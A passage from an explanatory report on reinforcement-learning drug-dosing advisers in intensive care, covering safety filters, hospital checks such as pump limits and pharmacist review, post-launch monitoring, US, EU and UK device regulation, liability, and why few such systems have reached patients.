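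The experiment shows that a filter can enforce written rules far better than training can, but not that the policy treats sepsis well. The policy's estimated survival rate was 78.4 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for random treatment on the same benchmark under the default settings.

If the filter alters one decision in five, patients receive a different policy from the one the developers trained, so the developers have to repeat the earlier estimates and hazard tests with the filter switched on. They should also find out why the policy needs so much correction.

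Choosing the rules is hard when patients differ. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) gives 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute as a typical vasopressor dose and cites a link between doses above 0.75 and higher mortality. A fixed cap at 0.75 would ignore differences in tolerance, and a patient in deep shock may need more. Part of the link with mortality probably arises because sicker patients get higher doses. A filter can therefore block doses that are clearly wrong and send borderline ones to a senior doctor. It should also limit sudden dose changes, which can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure.

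When the filter blocks a dose of 8 units, showing no dose, giving the reason and logging the event is safer than substituting the highest permitted dose, which would hide the fault from the nurse. The filter also needs to check the age and plausibility of each reading, because a high insulin rate may satisfy every rule if a contaminated sample gives a glucose of 400 mg/dL.

### The hospital's own barriers

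#### Order checks and pharmacists

When a doctor enters a prescription, order-entry software compares it with a database of doses, allergies and drug interactions. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, studied how well this works, using a test that almost 3,000 American hospitals took in 2024. In the test, prescribers enter unsafe orders for 10 to 14 fictitious patients and record which orders trigger a warning.

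One commercial database scored 94 per cent with all its warnings switched on. The hospitals that used it averaged between 61 and 69 per cent in 2017–2019, and individual scores in 2018 ranged from 24 to 100 per cent. That year the hospitals caught about 80 per cent of the excessive doses but only 36 per cent of the drugs that were unsafe for the patient's diagnosis. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the database, but the hospital results do not favour its product. In more recent studies of the test, overall scores were about 75 per cent.

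Hospitals have a reason to switch off warnings when most of them are clinically insignificant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49 to 96 per cent for drug-interaction alerts. It also describes a medical centre where staff received 48 alerts per admission. Of these, 92 per cent were clinically insignificant, so only about four mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75 per cent fewer alerts. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing many useless ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians dismiss important alerts too.

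Pharmacists provide another check. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, inspectors expect pharmacists in American hospitals to review nearly every order before the drug reaches the patient, except when a delay could cause harm. The pharmacists consider the patient's kidney function, weight, allergies and other drugs as well as the dose.

*Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* reports that reviewers at one Chinese hospital flagged 2.33 per cent of 709,040 orders in three months of 2019 and got 86 per cent of the flagged orders corrected. In the same months of 2020, after the hospital had added a database of rules, they flagged 1.66 per cent and got 99 per cent of those corrected. The number of flagged orders left uncorrected fell from about 2,300 to about 110. The comparison does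 not measure how many unsafe orders the reviewers missed, and other changes between the two years may have contributed to the fall.

The 8 units may not go through either check. For an insulin drip, a doctor often writes one order that lets nurses adjust the rate to reach a glucose target. The pharmacist approves that order once, and the hourly changes under it create no new order to check.

#### Infusion pumps

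The pump is the last automatic check on a dose. A modern smart pump has a drug library with two kinds of limit. If a rate is outside a *soft limit*, the pump warns the nurse, who can confirm the rate and continue. If it is outside a *hard limit*, the nurse must enter a different rate or stop using the library. Pumps can also warn when a single step changes the rate by a large percentage.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All the researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer.

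| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | not possible within the library |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change in one step | 20.3 | 97.8% |

Many overrides were probably correct. A nurse who sensibly raises insulin from 2 to 5 units per hour may get the same alert as one who wrongly raises it from 3 to 8. After dozens of alerts about harmless changes, a nurse has little reason to treat the next one differently, especially if the adviser also recommends 8 units.

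Hard limits accounted for 68 per cent of what the study calls "good catches". That figure says little about harm prevented, because the definition counts every hard-limit alert as a catch, and the data don't show what would have happened to the patient. Nurses can also bypass hard limits by running the pump without the library, as they did for 4 per cent of all infusions. (Not all of those were attempts to avoid a limit.)

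#### A second nurse

For high-risk drugs, many hospitals require two nurses to check the dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, found that nurses follow this rule inconsistently because of interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Even a documented check may not be independent, since the second nurse may only confirm what the first said. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list, and 48 per cent checked the dose.

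*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. Most of the reviewed studies had not established whether the checks were independent, so independent double checks may still reduce errors.

#### What gets through

The table shows what happens to the two faulty recommendations at each of these barriers, assuming that the pump warns of any increase above 75 per cent and has a hard limit of 20 units per hour.

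| Barrier | Mistake it was built to catch | 8 units instead of 4 | 4.8 units instead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-entry check | Wrong dose in a prescription | No new order to check | No new order to check |
| Pharmacist | Unsuitable order | Saw only the original order | Saw only the original order |
| Pump warning | Slip in programming | Warns, but the nurse can override | No warning |
| Pump hard limit | Gross overdose, such as 40 instead of 4 | Allows it | Allows it |
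| Second nurse | Misread or mistyped rate | May object, or may confirm that the pump matches the advice | Pump matches the advice |

Most of these barriers detect an unusual dose or a mismatch between two records, and a mistyped rate usually produces both. They would miss the software's 4.8 units, because the dose is ordinary and the pump shows exactly what the software recommended. The software can also repeat its error all day in every bed, whereas human slips vary from one infusion to the next. Because no single dose looks wrong, staff can find the fault only by comparing many patients.

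### Approval and testing before launch

A dosing policy affects prescriptions throughout a unit, so the hospital's medicines committee is better placed than the IT department to approve it. The committee needs advice from the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who will work with the system, and from an engineer who did not build it. Its approval should name one software version, one group of patients and one level of authority, so that a change to any of them requires a new decision. Zhao also asks for a record of who is responsible for approval, how the hospital will handle overrides and incidents, and what would trigger re-evaluation or a return to an earlier arrangement.

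Testing elsewhere cannot replace a test in the hospital that will use the system. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives the example of a widely used sepsis alarm from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Independent researchers found that the alarm detected only 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. A hospital could have discovered the poor detection by checking the alarm against about a hundred of its own sepsis cases.

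Co and colleagues found that the choice of record system explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in hospitals' scores, and concluded that each hospital's configuration matters far more. Their statistical model left most of the variation unexplained, so it doesn't prove this, but the gap between 94 per cent as supplied and about 66 per cent in use also suggests that configuration matters.

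A hospital can adapt the fictitious-patient test to a dosing adviser. Testers enter invented patients in a copy of the record system, connect a pump that is not attached to a patient, and insert test recommendations of 4.8, 6, 8 and 40 units per hour. They note which barrier, if any, stops each one. They should repeat the test after any change to the adviser, the record system, the pump library or the laboratory's measurement units.

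Existing alerts need testing too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when outpatient staff opened the patient's record.

### A monitoring plan for an insulin adviser

Zhao advises monitoring the doses a system recommends, patients' outcomes overall and by subgroup, the system's uncertainty, overrides, and changes in data quality. The plan below applies this to an advisory system in a unit that treats about 80 patients a month with insulin drips. The numbers are illustrative, and the hospital would have to set its own from a period of silent running.

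| Measure | Who reviews it | Investigate | Switch off for the whole unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose below 40 mg/dL, or a low needing emergency treatment | Duty doctor and pharmacist, the same day | Every case, with advice stopped for that patient | Two cases in 30 days after staff followed the advice |
| Patients with any reading below 70 mg/dL | Pharmacist, monthly | 14 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Average glucose after advice | Automatic, daily | Running total above 5 | No explanation within three days |
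| Doses blocked by the filter | Engineer, daily | Twice the rate in silent mode | A forbidden dose reaches the screen |
| Late, missing or implausible data | Automatic, continuous | More than 5% of decisions in a day | Data feed down for 30 minutes |
| Overrides, with reasons | Lead nurse, weekly | Rate halves or doubles | Reviewers find a repeated dangerous error |

The second row assumes that 10 per cent of patients had a low reading before launch, or about eight a month. If the true rate stays the same, 14 or more patients will have a low reading in about 3 per cent of months by chance. If the true rate doubles, the count will reach 14 in about three months out of four. A smaller unit would have to wait longer to be equally certain.

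The third row is meant to catch the small, repeated error. Each day the software calculates how far average glucose was below its level in silent mode, measured in standard deviations of the usual daily variation. Calling that number z, it updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 0.5)

If average glucose falls by one standard deviation and stays there, the running total grows by about 0.5 a day and passes 5 after about ten days. A rule that waited for a single day three standard deviations below normal would take 44 days on average. With no real change, the running total would give a false alarm about once in two and a half years. That figure assumes independent days, but the same patients may stay for several days, so the team should check the false-alarm rate on its own silent-mode data. A second total should track high glucose. The developers can plant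 a 20 per cent dosing error in a simulator to find out whether it would move the average far enough to be detected.

A fall in overrides needs investigating as much as a rise, because it may mean either that the advice has improved or that nurses have stopped checking it. The team should also review outcomes separately for patients with kidney failure, type 1 diabetes or recent surgery, pooling several months of data if necessary.

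Any nurse should be able to stop the advice for one patient, and the senior doctor or nurse on duty should be able to stop it for the unit without asking permission. Only the approving committee should be able to restart it.

When the system is off, the unit returns to its standard insulin protocol. Staff should start with a fresh glucose reading and the pump's actual delivery rate, since the system's last recommendation may be wrong. They also need regular practice with the protocol, because the system could fail at three in the morning with ten patients on insulin. Reinstalling an earlier version of the software is a poor emergency measure, because the old version will fail too if the fault came from a change in the laboratory's data.

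### How the adviser changes its own evidence

Once staff act on the system's advice, the hospital's records no longer describe care without it. Suppose that before launch, clinicians gave 100 of 200 similar patients a higher insulin rate and the other 100 a lower one. The system recommends the higher rate, and clinicians now give it to 180 of the next 200. The other 20 are mostly patients for whom someone had a reason to reject the advice, such as an interrupted feed. This leaves fewer patients for comparison, and they differ more from the rest. If developers retrain the policy on these records, it will learn largely from its own past recommendations, and clinicians' growing agreement with it will look like evidence that those recommendations were right.

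Outcomes also become harder to interpret. If the adviser recommends more frequent glucose checks, staff will find more episodes of low glucose even if patients have no more of them than before. The number recorded per patient would then rise without any new harm, so the team should also compare readings taken at fixed times of day.

The hospital therefore needs to store every recommendation with the software version, the data behind it, the previous pump rate, the rate the nurse chose and the reason for any difference. These records let analysts separate decisions that the adviser may have influenced from those it could not have influenced. To estimate what would have happened without the advice, which the records can't show, the hospital can randomly assign some weeks to the standard protocol, with the adviser running in silent mode, and compare patients who started insulin in those weeks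 with patients who started in the other weeks.

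## What regulators require and who answers for harm

A hospital can set its own limits on a dosing system, but device law determines what the maker must show before selling it. Regulators generally ask for more evidence when software acts with less human approval, and the American rules also depend on how much time staff have to check its advice. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no separate device rules for reinforcement learning, so their regulators treat a learned policy like any other dosing software.

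### Advice that needs no approval in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. Makers can sell such software without any FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the law's four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- **Inputs.** It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from a laboratory instrument, or patterns from a monitor or sensor.
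- **Information.** It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- **Recommendation.** It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- **Review.** The professional can independently review the basis for the advice, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA classes a single blood glucose result as information and readings from a continuous glucose sensor as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between the two. In one of its examples, even hourly pulse and oxygen readings taken from a patient's record count as a pattern.

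Under the recommendation condition, software may offer a list of treatments, even a ranked one, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". To meet the review condition, the maker should describe the inputs, the algorithm, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and the software should point out missing data. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail this condition whatever the maker discloses, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the output. It cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people must act urgently.

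According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's 2026 guidance on this software is more lenient than the 2022 version, which critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought went beyond the law. The FDA now declines to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

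That concession does little for dosing. Experts disagree about the right dose in sepsis, so a maker can hardly argue that only one is appropriate, and urgent decisions still fail the review condition. (A correction on 29 January deleted a reference to urgency from the discussion of the recommendation condition. The reference under the review condition stayed, so the result for urgent dosing is the same.)

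The guidance is not binding. The law also lets the health secretary order, after public notice and comment, that a software function count as a device if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The test applied to three systems

The table applies the conditions to three hypothetical products: software that recommends doses for sepsis, an insulin calculator whose doses a nurse must confirm, and a pump that sets its own rate. The FDA has not ruled on any of them.

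| Condition | Sepsis dose adviser | Insulin calculator with confirmation | Closed-loop pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Fails if it analyses trends from a monitor | Fails with a continuous sensor, unclear with hourly blood tests | Fails |
| Recommendation | Fails if it gives one dose | Fails, because it fills in one dose | Fails, because it acts by itself |
| Review | Fails for a patient in shock | Fails if the dose is due within minutes | Fails, because nobody reviews the dose |
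| Likely result | Device | Device | Device |

In FDA's examples, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids is not a device, but software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is. A system like the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for patients whose blood pressure may be falling, is closer to the alarm. Its developers could show several doses instead of one, as Tang and colleagues proposed, but that would not give the doctor more time.

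The FDA gives the example of a calculator that helps people with diabetes work out a mealtime insulin dose. It is a device because it is for patients and supports a time-critical decision. A hospital calculator is used by nurses, who count as health professionals, but it still produces a specific dose for an urgent decision, even with a confirmation button added.

The test depends on the use the maker intends, so a maker could evade it by describing a vasopressor adviser as a tool for planning treatment on the morning round, which staff could then consult during an emergency. A hospital that buys dosing software as an unregulated product should therefore ask which of the test's conditions the software would fail if it were judged by how staff expect to use it.

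### What the maker of a device has to show

Medical device makers have three main routes to the US market. *510(k)* clearance requires evidence that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The *De Novo* route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. *Premarket approval*, for the highest-risk devices, requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and usually involves clinical trials. An insulin calculator may be similar enough to an older product to qualify for 510(k) clearance, but an equivalent would be harder to find for a learned vasopressor adviser, which would probably need one of the other two routes.

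A maker needs permission from both the FDA and an ethics board to test an unapproved device that poses a significant risk to patients. A silent run may avoid this requirement, but a trial in which doctors act on the system's advice on vasopressors probably would not.

#### Closed-loop control

In 2023 the FDA issued guidance on physiological closed-loop control devices, which take measurements from a patient and adjust treatment automatically. It recommends that manufacturers define a *fallback mode*, the state the device enters when it can no longer control treatment safely, and test how control passes to a person. Stopping a vasopressor could be as dangerous as continuing it, so the better fallback for a vasopressor pump might be to hold the last safe rate and sound an alarm.

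The FDA recommends studying how operators behave, since people who supervise an automatic device can become complacent, lose track of the patient's condition or lose the skill to take over. Manufacturers can draw part of their evidence from simulated patients if they show that the simulation is credible for that purpose.

A dedicated US regulation puts automated insulin controllers for diabetes in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The maker must supply clinical data that represent the intended patients, and a study showing that users can operate the controller safely. It must also show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and that the device records critical events. The FDA can require further data collection after launch to look for rare harms.

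These rules are demanding, but they do not automatically apply to intensive care. As with the diabetes simulator, the maker would need separate evidence for patients on an insulin drip and might need a different route to market.

#### Plans for retrained software

Retraining can change a policy's doses without any visible change to the product. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. Since late 2022, US law has allowed a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA approves with the original device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission.

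In the plan's three parts, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. For an insulin calculator, a plan might allow retraining twice a year on records from more hospitals, with the same inputs, patient group and maximum dose. Each version would have to pass the hazard scenarios and a planted-error test before release.

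Moving from confirmation to closed-loop control would not fit such a plan, because it changes the intended use. A new reward would also fit poorly, since it changes what the system optimizes and the old safety limits may not cover the new behaviour. Even for routine retraining, the protocol should test more than agreement with recent care, because that care will partly reflect the calculator's own advice.

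### The European Union

The European Medical Device Regulation applies to software used for treatment even when a doctor makes the final decision. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default, class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

On a plain reading of the Regulation, a sepsis dose adviser belongs in class III, because a wrong vasopressor dose can kill. An insulin calculator belongs in at least class IIb, and in class III if its errors could realistically cause fatally low blood sugar. The closed-loop pump is most clearly in class III, because the Regulation gives closed-loop systems as an example of that class. In both classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it is sold.

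Hospitals that build their own software have a partial exemption. They may use it within the institution without review by a notified body if they document its safety and performance and justify that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They may not pass it to another legal entity.

The EU's AI Act classes medical AI that needs assessment by a notified body as *high-risk* and adds duties for it. Makers must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign trained people to that oversight and monitor the system in use. Like the American change plan, the Act lets makers specify changes at the first assessment and carry them out later without another assessment.

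In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the start of these high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect the device rules, which have applied since 2021. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, so a developer planning a 2028 launch should check the law again before relying on the new date.

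### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, based on older EU law. Under these rules, much advisory software falls into class I, the lowest class, which the maker can certify without an independent assessment. So the same sepsis adviser could need a full assessment in France and far less in England. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, plans to move higher-risk software into higher classes. A closed-loop pump already needs independent assessment because it gives a potentially dangerous drug. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

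Since June 2025, medical device makers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. These duties help only if someone recognises that the software contributed to an incident, which is unlikely when every dose is just slightly too high.

The MHRA also runs a supervised testing scheme, the AI Airlock, which began in 2024. A few makers work with the regulator and the NHS on problems that existing rules handle badly, such as how to test a system's explanations or monitor a system whose performance changes. Taking part doesn't permit a maker to sell its product. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

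### What the US roadmap would change

In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public insurance programmes, published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that CMS wants a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness, payment based on patients' outcomes, and national standards in place of differing state rules. Adoption would be voluntary and start with lower-risk uses, and systems would gain autonomy as evidence accumulated.

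The roadmap mainly concerns payment and does not replace the FDA's device test. It singles out chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching for outcome payments, so an insulin adviser for people at home could benefit. A sepsis adviser in intensive care fits these plans less well.

"Better than today" is a sensible aim for a dosing system, but it leaves the hardest choices open. Today's care could mean an average doctor, a specialist or a written protocol. A system could also be better on average but worse for some patients, as with the imatinib software that brought more patients onto target but moved several others off it. If makers could show improvement from past records alone, the AI Clinician would have passed in 2018, even though its estimate implied almost no deaths from sepsis.

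A payment formula can also fail in the same ways as a reward function. If CMS pays for lower average glucose, a maker has a financial reason to accept more episodes of dangerously low glucose, unless the formula cuts the payment enough for those episodes.

### Clinician, hospital or maker

Even after regulators allow a system onto the market, an injured patient in the United States may sue the clinician for negligent care, the hospital for how it chose or ran the system, or the maker for a defective product. The route to market can affect claims against the maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims against makers of devices with premarket approval. Makers of devices cleared through a 510(k) generally have less protection.

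Contract terms can also affect who is liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A maker of dosing software has reason to use similar wording, even if it knows that busy doctors accept nearly every dose the software recommends.

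#### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has argued for limits on doctors' liability for AI since at least 2023. In late October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health organisations. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets *indemnification clauses*, contract terms in which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's legal losses.

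In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended. Makers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose performance data and known limitations. An organisation that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. The AMA gives the example of plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results, where a doctor may have no way to verify the advice.

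That example is persuasive for dosing. If a data feed drops the latest potassium result and the screen doesn't show that it's missing, the hospital or the maker is better placed to prevent the error than the doctor who reads the advice. The proposal is harder to apply when the dose is plainly wrong. The intended use of an advisory system normally includes the doctor's own judgement, so a doctor who approves ten times the normal insulin rate without looking has arguably not used it as intended. Much would depend on how a law defined "intended use".

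Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because the inner workings of many systems make faults hard to find. That is reasonable for faults in the model, but a maker cannot see that one ward has changed its feeding schedule or that nurses have stopped checking. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Its position does not address who should compensate a harmed patient.

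#### When a doctor overrules the software

Disagreeing with AI could also put doctors at greater risk of losing a malpractice case, according to mock-jury research reported by Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *Docs' AI risk*. Mock juries do not hear weeks of evidence, so the effect in real trials may differ. But advisory dosing relies on doctors to refuse bad doses, and fear of losing a lawsuit would make them less willing to do so.

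The reasons doctors give for overriding the software, which hospitals collect for monitoring, can also show a jury that a doctor had information the software lacked. Hospitals should avoid policies that treat a high acceptance rate as a sign of good performance.

Who answers for harm depends on how much authority the system has. If it only advises, the doctor who writes the order has made a decision that a court can examine. With a closed-loop pump, nobody approves each dose, so a claim is more likely to concern the design, the alarms, the choice of patient or a failure to respond to an alert. The most awkward arrangement is one in which a nurse confirms each dose the system proposes, because she may be legally responsible for a dose she had ten seconds to check.

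European law is shifting more liability onto manufacturers. A new EU directive on product liability covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so a patient injured by a defect does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could matter for a learned policy, since even its developers may be unable to explain a particular dose.

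### Whether to demand proof of better outcomes

None of the routes described here always requires a maker to prove that patients live longer or have fewer complications than under current care. Unregulated advice needs no evidence before sale, and a 510(k) requires equivalence to an older device. Automated insulin controllers need clinical data, but the data can cover glucose control rather than survival or complications. In Europe, makers of class III devices normally have to run a clinical investigation, but it doesn't have to show superiority.

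The FDA also withdrew its general guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The legal standards for approval did not change. Three weeks later, the decision-support guidance still listed the international version of the withdrawn document among the policies the agency intends to follow, so makers may be unsure how much of the document still applies.

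The argument for requiring evidence from patient outcomes is strong in sepsis, because every less demanding form of evidence has failed there at least once. Estimates from past records favoured giving no drugs, and patients whose care matched a policy may have been less ill. A hospital also can't count on noticing harm after launch. With 200 sepsis patients a year and a mortality of 22.5 per cent, it expects 45 deaths, and chance alone moves that number by about 12 in either direction. A policy that raised mortality by 2 percentage points would cause four extra deaths a year at that hospital, too few to detect, and 2,000 a year across 500 such hospitals.

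A trial able to detect a 2-point change needs about 13,200 patients. By the time it finished, the maker might have replaced the software, and if the policy worked, patients outside the trial would have gone without it. Much existing practice never passed such a trial either. In its roadmap, quoted by Bettelheim, CMS similarly asks for the risks of AI to be weighed against the "avoidable errors of the status quo". But those errors justify using a new policy only if it makes fewer or less harmful ones, and nobody has shown that in sepsis.

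Regulators should therefore require evidence that matches the developer's claim, as a hospital would. A randomised trial of glucose control, with monitoring for rarer harms, can be enough for an insulin calculator meant to make dosing easier. A sepsis adviser meant to improve survival needs a trial that measures survival. To limit the delay, regulators could let hospitals start using the adviser at randomly assigned times, with those still waiting as the comparison group. The adviser would still have to complete the silent run and the supervised stage first.

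## Why few systems have reached patients

In 2018 the developers of the AI Clinician concluded that it could improve outcomes in sepsis. Eight years later, nobody appears to have published results from patients treated according to its recommendations, and most similar systems have not reached a hospital ward.

### How far the research has got

Only three of the 50 offline studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed tested a policy in people. The studies are split even more unevenly by data source.

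| Data source | Past records only | Simulated patients | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 9 | 2 | 3 |

None of the 36 studies that used MIMIC, the free Boston database, went beyond testing on past records. All three human studies used policies trained on local data.

The list shows what each paper reported, so it leaves out follow-up work such as the AI Clinician's hospital studies. It also starts in 2016. Zhao cites an earlier exception, a 2014 study in which Moore, Pyeatt and Doufas used reinforcement learning to control doses of the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers.

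*Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, by Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, found 36 papers on reinforcement learning in intensive care published up to March 2022. Thirty described prototypes or models and six described validation. Every article reported that its algorithm outperformed clinicians on past data, so that result cannot help a hospital choose among the algorithms. Every article also had a high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers evaluated the policy, and none showed that patients did better.

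Other kinds of AI for intensive care have the same problem. In 2020, Fleuren and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and judged none of the systems ready for use. Only 1 per cent had examined clinical outcomes. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* cites a 2021 review that found 18 prospective studies among 494, or 3.6 per cent, slightly lower than the 6 per cent in Frost and colleagues' list. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still puts the share of retrospective studies above 95 per cent. VentPilot, a ventilator system published in October 2026, also relies on past records.

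None of these reviews describes a reinforcement-learned policy that doses drugs in routine care, and Zhao calls most reported progress "far from routine intervention". Such a product may still exist, since a company could use the method without disclosing it.

### Dosing algorithms already in use

Software sets drug doses for patients every day, but by methods other than reinforcement learning. Any explanation of why few reinforcement-learned systems have reached patients also has to account for the success of these products.

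People with type 1 diabetes use *automated insulin delivery* at home. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and a controller adjusts the insulin pump. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, uses a classic engineering method that responds to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Tandem's Control-IQ and Insulet's Omnipod 5 use *model predictive control*, which forecasts glucose with equations, chooses the insulin accordingly and repeats the calculation with the next reading. In a six-month trial with 168 people, Control-IQ raised the share of time that glucose was in the target range from 61 to 71 per cent, while the comparison group stayed at 59 per cent.

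Some of these controllers learn in a limited sense. Omnipod 5, for example, updates its estimate of the wearer's daily insulin needs. It adjusts a few numbers in a controller that engineers designed, but does not search for a new policy that maximises a reward.

*Hospital insulin software* can be simpler still. Glucommander, a widely used American program, originally calculated the drip rate as

units per hour = multiplier × (glucose − 60).

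With a multiplier of 0.02 and a glucose of 210 mg/dL, this gives 3 units per hour. If glucose does not fall enough, the program raises the multiplier to 0.03, which gives 4.5 units per hour at the same reading. The program adapts to the patient by a fixed rule, and a nurse can check the result with a calculator.

*Anaemia software* helps dialysis clinics dose drugs that stimulate the production of red blood cells. Fresenius Medical Care's Anemia Control Model uses a neural network trained on past patients' data to predict haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, under different doses. The program then suggests the dose that should bring haemoglobin into a target range chosen by people, and a doctor decides whether to accept it.

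In 2005, Gaweda and colleagues at the University of Louisville tested reinforcement learning for controlling haemoglobin in simulated patients. They later ran a randomised trial in 62 dialysis patients, using model predictive control instead of reinforcement learning. Haemoglobin was in range in 72.5 per cent of tests with the software and 61.9 per cent with the standard protocol.

| | Insulin pump at home | Hospital insulin software | Anaemia software | Sepsis dose adviser |
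|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Glucose range | Glucose range | Haemoglobin range | None agreed |
| How often staff or sensors measure it | Every 5 minutes | About hourly | Every few weeks | Survival, once |
| Testing without patients | Simulator that the FDA accepts | Formula that staff can check by hand | Equations for red-cell production | No trusted simulator |
| Limits on the dose | Cap on automatic insulin | Pump limits, nurse's confirmation | Doctor's approval | Developers must add them |

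Feedback on a dose has to be fast compared with the harm a wrong dose causes, which does not always mean within minutes. In anaemia treatment, haemoglobin takes weeks to respond, but harm from a slightly wrong dose also builds up slowly, so the clinic usually has time to correct it.

The agreed target matters at least as much as the speed. Finding a safer target was the hardest part of the work behind these products, and researchers had already done it in large randomised trials. In NICE-SUGAR, a trial with 6,104 intensive-care patients, more patients died when doctors aimed for a glucose of 81–108 mg/dL than when they aimed for 180 or less (27.5 against 24.9 per cent). In kidney disease trials, patients had more strokes and other serious events when doctors aimed for near-normal haemoglobin. A developer can now build software that keeps patients in a safer range without proving again that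 the range is safe. Nobody has an equivalent range for fluid and vasopressors in sepsis, so a sepsis policy has to find the right treatment as well as deliver it.

Reinforcement learning has gone furthest with drugs that act quickly on something staff can measure repeatedly. Insulin and propofol are both such drugs, and learned dosing systems for each have been tested in people in small studies. The type of problem seems to predict progress better than the type of algorithm, though with so few examples this is only suggestive.

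### Which explanations fit

**Academic rewards.** A doctoral student can download MIMIC, train a new algorithm and publish within a year, while a hospital trial may take longer than the whole doctorate. If careers shaped the field, we would expect many new methods tested on the same free data and few attempts to validate them, and the reviews found this pattern. At least 14 of the 50 studies concern sepsis, and all 14 were tested only on past records. Frost and colleagues report that every method in the list that first models how patients change was custom-made, so even comparing them is difficult. The pattern doesn't prove that careers are the cause, because free data also attract computer scientists who have no patients to treat. Zhao argues that requiring every paper to claim immediate clinical impact encourages overstatement, and proposes that funders support each stage of the evidence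 separately.

The cost of trials explains only part of why few systems have reached patients. A trial of deaths in sepsis needs thousands of patients, while a trial of glucose control can need only about 150, so high costs would favour small trials. The three human studies fit that pattern, since they were small and measured glucose, movement and urine leakage. But NICE-SUGAR shows that intensive care researchers can organise a trial with thousands of patients when the question seems important enough. Cost also doesn't explain why so few teams have published even a silent run, which needs no comparison group and doesn't change anyone's treatment.

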